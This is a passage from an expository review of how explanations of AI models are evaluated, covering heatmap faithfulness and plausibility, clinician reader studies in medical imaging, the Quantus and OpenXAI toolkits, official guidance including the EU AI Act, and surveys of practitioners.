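Finally, it stretches the result to the size of the original image. If the grids are 7 by 7 and the X-ray is 224 by 224 pixels, each number covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. The heatmap can therefore show roughly where the network detected something, but not what it detected.

Suppose that a network looks for infection at the tip of a tooth's root, which appears on an X-ray as a dark patch. In the training data, most of the infected teeth had already had root canal treatment, which leaves a bright filling that ends right beside the patch. The network has learned to recognise the filling. For one infected tooth, a researcher paints out each feature in turn, with these invented results:

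| X-ray | Network's probability of infection |
|---|---|
| Original, with the dark patch and the filling | 92% |
| Dark patch painted out | 90% |
| Filling painted out | 25% |

The diagnosis is correct and the heatmap covers the infection, but the network would have given much the same diagnosis for a healthy tooth with a filling. The heatmap is still accurate, because the network did use that part of the image.

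A dentist will approve this heatmap. Her approval shows that the explanation is plausible, because the heatmap highlights an area where a dentist would look. If she had rejected it for highlighting the edge of the film, her response would have been more informative, because it would have revealed a fault in either the network or the explanation method.

Measuring how much the heatmap overlaps a marked lesion (an area of diseased tissue) makes the same judgement more precise and allows comparisons between methods. The dentist outlines the infection before seeing the heatmap, so the heatmap can't affect her outline. But the infection and the end of the filling are in the same place, so the heatmap scores well on this measure too. Overlap is a reasonable measure if the heatmap is only meant to show the dentist where to look.

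Painting out the two features separately tests faithfulness, and it is the only one of these checks that identifies the fault directly. As with other deletion tests, the network may respond abnormally to the retouched X-ray. The researcher also has to suspect the filling before thinking to remove it.

A reader study that compares the network's advice with and without the heatmap can show whether the heatmap helps dentists, but the result will depend heavily on which teeth it includes. If every tooth with a filling is infected, the heatmap will look harmless or even helpful. If some of them have healed, the network will wrongly report an infection in those too, and a heatmap over the root may lead a hesitant dentist to agree. The study would then show this harm without identifying its cause.

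Al-Hammad and colleagues also distinguish expert appraisal, which can establish plausibility, from reader studies, which can show whether an explanation changes decisions. They warn that an explanation experts find plausible may not improve diagnosis, or may encourage people to rely on the AI when they shouldn't.

### Clinicians' opinions and their diagnoses

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed only studies in which health professionals evaluated the explanations. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and included 51 studies from 9,305 records. Although their search terms covered physicians and questionnaires, they rejected 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

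For each outcome, they recorded whether studies that measured it explicitly found a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | None | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians trust the AI | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians' decisions improve | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinicians find the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
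| Clinicians are protected from wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions than it appears, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted either AI without explanations or no AI at all as the baseline. In one of the studies with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The heatmap's 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it could have come from taking another look at the scan. When the neurosurgeons changed their minds after seeing the heatmap, 31% of the changes were wrong.

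It isn't clear how many of the other 22 positive results have this problem. The table also gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as a study of 97. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

They give results on diagnosis for three of those eight, and explanations did not improve it in any of them. One is the study of neurosurgeons. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed explanations. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI support, and found the detailed ones harder to understand. The third took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with GradCAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 cases. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Since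 they apparently acted on neither the prediction nor the heatmap, the study doesn't show whether the heatmaps made any difference.

Some results are favourable. Four of the 51 studies involved real or nearly real patient care, and one of these reported a significant improvement in diagnosis across three medical centres. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. However, clinicians' ratings can be unreliable. In a test with six kinds of AI output, 27 ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought they did.

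Explanations have their weakest record in protecting clinicians from wrong advice, and there is very little evidence on this. In one study, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw. Ud Din and colleagues treat this as a sign of uncritical acceptance, but they describe the figure inconsistently. In one passage they apply it to cases where the AI's advice was deliberately wrong, which would be alarming. Elsewhere they describe it as the rate for the AI's predictions in general, and following 86% of the advice could be sensible if the AI is usually right.

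A larger experiment supports their concern. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores made them less likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand. That is a good reason to exclude it from a review of AI explanations, but the result is arguably more worrying because the heatmaps didn't have the faults of an automated method.

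### Are examples better than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues think heatmaps and other attributions mostly improve clinicians' opinions of the AI, while examples and concepts do more to improve their decisions. The examples can be similar past cases or counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the AI to give a different diagnosis. They reason that a clinician has to compare an example with the patient's scan, but can look at a heatmap without thinking much about it.

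This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The main study that Ud Din and colleagues cite randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two attribution methods. The counterfactual group did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues note that these participants were not experts, so the largest group in their review of clinicians' views was not made up of experienced clinicians. All three groups received explanations, so the study can't show that counterfactuals are better than no explanation.

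Diagnoses improved in two smaller studies. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when 16 clinicians saw similar cases. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In a third study, however, explanations based on typical examples and on concepts made six clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result as a weakness of attribution methods, although their table classifies the method as example-based.

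They also compare three studies of prostate scans. In two, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly or did no better at finding lesions with them. In the third, seven radiologists using interactive explanations based on concepts reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. The shared specialty and task make these studies easier to compare, but they used different designs and few readers. This evidence is too weak to justify a hospital replacing its attribution maps, but it gives researchers good reason to compare the two kinds of explanation in one large trial.

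### Trials that showed clinicians where to look

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* isolated the effect of annotations better than most experiments. Physicians received correct diagnostic advice about X-rays, with or without an annotation on the image. A label attributed the advice to either an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate with annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI, and those who weren't specialists in reading X-rays benefited considerably.

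So a mark on the image can help. But because all the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't show whether a mark would also make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The annotations tested the value of pointing at the right place. Since the researchers could attribute the advice to either source, the annotations didn't need to reflect any model's reasoning, which is another way an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

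A recent trial on brain scans did include wrong advice, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a report on a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 CT scans without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions and annotated scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the participants came from ten countries and that some thought aloud or had their eye movements tracked.

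Correct advice with annotations increased the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) compared with no AI. A clinician who would diagnose 70% of such scans correctly alone would diagnose about 81% correctly with this advice. Reading time did not fall significantly.

The headline says that explainable AI improves accuracy, but the comparison can't show that the annotations caused the improvement, because plain predictions might have helped just as much. The comparison also leaves out the 20% of cases in which the advice was wrong. Yesil reports only one comparison between annotated advice and plain predictions, in which clinicians rated the annotated advice slightly more useful.

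The trial's other main finding is that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is probably partly because the AI was right 80% of the time. Suppose a clinician receives correct advice on 40 scans and wrong advice on 10. If she rejects 15% of the correct advice, she makes 6 errors, and if she accepts 40% of the wrong advice, she makes 4 more. Rejecting correct advice causes more errors even though she is much worse at recognising wrong advice. If the AI were right about only 30 of the 50 scans, the same rates would produce 4.5 errors from rejecting correct advice and 8 from accepting wrong advice.

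Other trials show why predictions without explanations need their own stage or group. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days before they saw any explanations. By contrast, the commercial head-scan software that Novak (2026) tested presents its findings together with an overlay marking their location. Comparing readers with and without this software measures the combined effect of the findings and the overlay. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs that information, but the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the overlay itself.

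### Deciding before or after seeing the AI

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People also relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view. The researchers suggest that software should make users commit to an initial diagnosis before showing them the AI's output.

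This advice may not suit the clinicians in the brain-scan trial, who lost more by ignoring the AI than by trusting it. Someone who has already committed to a diagnosis could find it harder to accept a correction. A hospital would need to find out whether its own clinicians more often reject correct AI advice or follow wrong AI advice, which requires a record of their decisions in both cases.

None of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or stopped paying attention to its explanations. The studies also lacked patient outcomes. Research on diagnoses by large language models, which can give their reasons in ordinary medical language, has a similar gap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have mainly assessed whether these diagnoses are correct and have neglected how the explanations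 influence physicians' decisions.

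## Which frameworks and tools are in use

There is plenty of evidence that researchers cite evaluation frameworks and turn them into software, but much less evidence that researchers apply them in new studies or that organisations use them in everyday work. Only evidence from the workplace could show that an explanation changed a real decision.

### Frameworks as vocabulary

Dembinsky and colleagues describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme as one of the most prevalent in the literature, but they present it as two kinds of evaluation, automated metrics and tests with people, grouping lay people and experts together in the second. This hides the difference between volunteers doing a simplified task and loan officers doing their job, which matters a great deal for judging whether explanations are useful.

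The original scheme was also a protocol for matching evaluations to claims, but most researchers seem to use the three levels to label an evaluation rather than to choose one. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often optimise metrics such as faithfulness without checking whether they correlate with usefulness in any application. The fraud-detection experiments by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues are exceptions, because they tested explanations with the analysts who would use them.

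Reviewers have used newer frameworks in the same way. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) sorted the metrics available in software by the Co-12 properties. Four of its six authors had also worked on Co-12, so this isn't independent adoption. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explainability in models that combine several types of data, borrowed six categories of metric from the software library Quantus. Neither review used a framework to evaluate a particular explanation method.

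### Quantus

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, introduced a free Python library for evaluating explanations of neural networks. They wanted to replace the ad hoc tests that researchers were writing for themselves, often with different settings and contradictory results. Their first paper counted 27 metrics in Quantus and five in three other libraries combined. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* page, part of an index of research software, now lists 37:

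| Category | Metrics | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12 | Whether inputs with larger attributions affect the output more |
| Robustness | 8 | Whether explanations stay similar after small changes to the input |
| Localisation | 7 | Whether the attribution falls inside a marked region |
| Randomisation | 4 | Whether the explanation changes with the model's parameters or the class being explained |
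| Complexity | 3 | Whether a few inputs carry most of the attribution |
| Axiomatic | 3 | Whether the explanation obeys a stated mathematical rule |

All of these are functionally-grounded. The localisation metrics measure plausibility when people have drawn the regions.

One of the axiomatic metrics, completeness, checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and for a comparison input x′:

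Σ eᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The attribution for our original loan applicant passes because its 25, 20 and −5 points add up to the 40 points she fell short by. An attribution that assigned all 40 points to the day of the week would also pass.

To run an evaluation in Quantus, the user supplies a trained model, some inputs, the outputs to explain and the attributions. The user then chooses a metric, adjusts its settings and calls it, which can take as little as one line of code. Robustness metrics also require the function that produces the explanations, because Quantus has to generate new ones for the altered inputs.

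Choosing a metric's settings is harder than writing its code. Hedström and colleagues give an example of a deletion test that replaces pixels with black and ignores whether attributions are positive or negative. Quantus can run several metrics on several explanation methods at once and treats each combination of settings as a separate metric, so users can check whether their conclusions depend on the replacement value. Hedström and colleagues demonstrate this check on photographs and warn that results can be highly sensitive to such choices.

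The project's description also warns that the researchers who proposed the metrics have not verified these implementations. It adds that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims, citing the use of entropy to measure complexity as an example. A metric's inclusion in a well-tested library therefore doesn't establish that the metric is valid.

Quantus has a modest but growing following on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to show interest or find them again later. It had 271 stars when Le and colleagues surveyed it, 580 in February 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms, and 620 that August. Development has been uneven, with more than a year between version 0.5.3 and the next release around July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

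Stars don't show whether anyone ran the software, and a download count would include people who installed it but never used it. New research built on Quantus is better evidence of use. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) offers its method for judging explanation quality as part of the library, but the code for its experiments is in a repository under Hedström's username, so this isn't independent adoption either. Even an organization that runs all 37 metrics, such as a bank, might ignore the results and keep its existing explanation method.

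### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a toolkit that is closer to what a bank needs. The first release covers tabular data and includes three credit datasets of 1,000 to 102,209 records each. It also provides trained models, six attribution methods, a baseline that assigns attributions at random, and 11 metrics of faithfulness and stability.

A user loads a dataset and one of its two models, a logistic regression or a small neural network. The user then generates explanations with one of the methods and passes them, along with the name of a metric, to an evaluator. A researcher with a new method can add its code and compare it with the others on a public leaderboard.

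Six of the metrics compare an explanation with a known answer. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If the explanation's top three inputs include two of the true top three, the score is 2/3. The other five metrics compare the order or the signs of the attributions.

Another two metrics don't require knowing the correct explanation. One changes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important, the other changes those it ranks as unimportant, and both measure how much the model's predicted probability changes. The remaining three measure stability. Agarwal and colleagues also compare average scores between groups, such as men and women, to check whether a method explains decisions about one group less well. A difference shows that the quality of the explanations varies between groups, but not that the model discriminates.

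They tested the methods on a dataset of home-equity credit lines, using a logistic regression. These are some of the results:

| Method | Feature agreement | Change in probability after altering important inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random attributions | 0.149 | 0.039 |

Higher is better in both columns, so SHAP looks barely better than chance. But this probably says more about the answer key than about SHAP. A logistic regression multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and converts the total into a probability f. Its gradient is

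∂f/∂xᵢ = f(1 − f)wᵢ

The factor f(1 − f) is positive and the same for every input feature, so the gradients always have the same order and signs as the weights. The credit data are real and have no constructed answer, so the explanations appear to have been scored against the weights themselves. If so, the gradient method was certain to get a perfect score.

For a model that adds up weighted inputs, SHAP gives each input roughly its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In the earlier three-input loan model, income had the largest weight, but savings accounted for most of the difference between the applicant and the average. The gradient therefore ranks income first, while SHAP ranks savings first. Both rankings are correct about the model, but their top inputs don't match, so SHAP would score 0 for feature agreement with k = 1.

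The second column may have a similar bias. If the test adds the same amount of noise to every input, the effect on the output depends mainly on the weights, however far the applicant is from the average. A bank that relied on these results might reject SHAP even though its comparison with other applicants is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

Ranking the methods by stability changes the order again. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged their logistic regression results over all their datasets, integrated gradients had the best stability scores, 1.95 and 1.86 on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. LIME and SHAP scored between roughly 10 and 15, in the same range as random attributions. A user who wants explanations that are both faithful and stable could not choose LIME on its faithfulness results alone.

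OpenXAI also generates artificial data designed to prevent a model from relying on different fields from those in the answer key. The inputs are independent of one another, so a model can't substitute one for another. Agarwal and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these data must follow the answer key. This independence makes the data less realistic, since income, savings and card use are rarely independent in a bank's files.

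### What 17 toolkits measure

Le and colleagues looked for software that could evaluate explanations, mainly by searching GitHub in December 2022. They found 17 toolkits, 12 of them built specifically for evaluation. The other five mainly produce explanations but include some metrics.

According to the survey, the 12 evaluation toolkits had a total of 607 GitHub stars, while Captum, a general library for generating explanations, had about 3,600. Stars are a crude measure, but a difference this large suggests that many more people were interested in generating explanations than in checking them.

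The toolkits contained 86 metrics, most of them for attributions. Fifty-two could evaluate heatmaps, 51 could evaluate other lists of feature importance, and many could evaluate both. Only two worked for decision trees or rules. Eight toolkits covered just one of the Co-12 properties, most often correctness. Quantus covered the most, with six.

Five properties had no metric in any toolkit, including context, the property closest to usefulness. Le and colleagues say context may be better evaluated through user studies.

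They also tested whether different toolkits give the same result for the same metric. They chose infidelity, which had the most implementations. It treats an explanation as a prediction of how the model will respond to a change I in the inputs:

infidelity = average of [I · e − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I · e is the sum of each input's change multiplied by its attribution, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change in the model's output. A faithful explanation should predict the actual change well, so a lower score is better.

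Le and colleagues explained a model's classification of one handwritten digit using integrated gradients, GradientShap (a gradient-based version of SHAP) and a plain gradient map. They scored all three with the metric's original code and with three toolkits, leaving every setting at its default:

| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient | Plain gradient ÷ integrated gradients |
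|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the plain gradient scores 216 times worse than integrated gradients in Quantus and only 1.3 times worse in Captum. Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the toolkits changing the input in different ways by default. They advise researchers to report the toolkit version and settings, and to compare scores only within one toolkit. The agreement on ranking is encouraging, but it comes from a single image, and in the earlier experiments rankings could vary considerably from one image to another.

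### Official guidance and law

Official documents are much more general about what explanations should achieve. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and that its intended users be able to understand them. It also asks that explanations correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and that the system operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident.

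NIST treats understanding and faithfulness as separate requirements, as the research literature does. It doesn't prescribe a metric or a passing score for either. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the supplier of such a system to provide instructions and make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, people such as our applicant can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers certain decisions that are based on a high-risk system and significantly and adversely affect the person.

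Neither article specifies a metric or a threshold. If a bank told an applicant it had rejected her because of her card balances, when her postcode had decided the outcome, it would hardly have given her the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 provides no way for her or a regulator to find this out. A bank could use a faithfulness test as evidence that its explanations are true, though it would still have to justify its choice of test.

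### Explanations at work

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an early interview study of how organisations used explanations, found that most were for machine-learning engineers debugging models rather than for the people the models affected. An applicant might therefore benefit if an engineer uses an explanation to fix a fault in the model, but an explanation she never sees wouldn't help her contest her own refusal.

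In a newer survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people about a recent project in which they had used methods for explaining opaque models. Respondents could choose several answers to each question. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

Convenience influenced people's choice of method more than evidence did. Eighteen people chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular, while ten cited rigorous research and testing. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques.

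They checked whether their explanations were correct in these ways:

| How respondents checked | Number of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Conducted a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

The most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, tests only whether they are plausible. The five respondents who expected their explanations to be correct said this was because the explanations matched expectations, which is a less careful version of the same test. Fifteen respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of their explanations.

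Even so, 15 said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and only one said not at all. These answers are evidence that researchers find explanations useful in their own work, but they are self-reports. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that an earlier study found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

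The respondents are also a poor sample of organisations, since twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry. The survey therefore can't show how often explanations influence decisions in banks or hospitals.

Another nine people had used only models simple enough to interpret directly. Seven of them said this had helped significantly and two said moderately, a better result than among the 34. Nine people are too few for a reliable comparison, and they may have had easier problems. But they didn't have to check whether a separate explanation method accurately described their model.

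### Do explanations change what people do?

Moshkovitz and colleagues use this survey to support their position paper's argument that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows". They say researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the explanations were for and how to recognise a good one. As a result, people produce explanations and discard them without acting on them.

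A saliency map for a mammogram, for example, may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, but it doesn't help her make a diagnosis or decide what to do next. Counterfactuals have a clearer purpose, but they are also useless if nobody can act on them.

An informative explanation may not help someone who cannot act on it. If an attribution shows that a loan model relies on postcodes, a developer can retrain the model, while a loan officer may only be able to report the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify who will use an explanation, what that person can change and how the change will reach the model.

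Some explanations have also failed when researchers tried to use them. Sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from inside a network, have done worse than simpler techniques at steering a model's behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for these autoencoders on practical tasks and gave research on them a lower priority. In that case, evidence about usefulness changed an organisation's decision about its own research.

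The paper's general claim that explanations rarely influence workflows has less support. Neither its count of conference papers nor its survey measured how often explanations led to action. In the survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped at least moderately. Thirteen said they had encountered challenges integrating explanations into their existing workflows. The paper later describes this as being unable to integrate them, but some of the 13 may have overcome the problem.

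Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that practitioners ignore automated metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to their work. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask why people hadn't used metrics. Some may not have known the metrics existed, or may not have had time to learn the software.

Debugging is the most convincing counterexample, because a developer who uses an explanation to find a fault can fix the model immediately and then test the fix without relying on the explanation. About 76% of the conference papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit of this general kind, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding a misleading pattern in the data. However, these claims concerned the papers' own experiments and were not reports from organisations.

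Srinivas (2026), one of the position paper's authors, gives an example from industry in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. In 2023 he helped organise a workshop specifically for applications of XAI. The organisers received surprisingly few papers about applications, but one described using XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells. Factories may suit XAI well because engineers can adjust the process an explanation identifies and measure whether the product improves.

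Srinivas and his colleagues ran the survey partly to find out whether companies were doing more of this work without publishing it, but only six respondents worked in industry, too few to settle the question. Companies have little reason to publish how they fixed an embarrassing fault, so the number of published cases probably underestimates how often explanations help with debugging.

The position paper also addresses the objection that theory often follows practice. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked, so perhaps useful explanation methods will appear before definitions do. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that neural networks were visibly getting better at their tasks, whereas XAI has no comparable measure of progress. Their reply is good, but it applies less to debugging, where developers can count the faults they find.

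As a remedy, they propose testing automated metrics against performance on a particular task. A bank could run an experiment to see whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes when they see explanations that score well on a deletion test. If they do, the bank could use the test to screen new explanation methods for that task, with occasional further studies to check that the relationship still holds. Otherwise, it could stop using the score to choose explanations for its officers. This proposal is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017, but it also requires researchers to validate each metric separately for each task.
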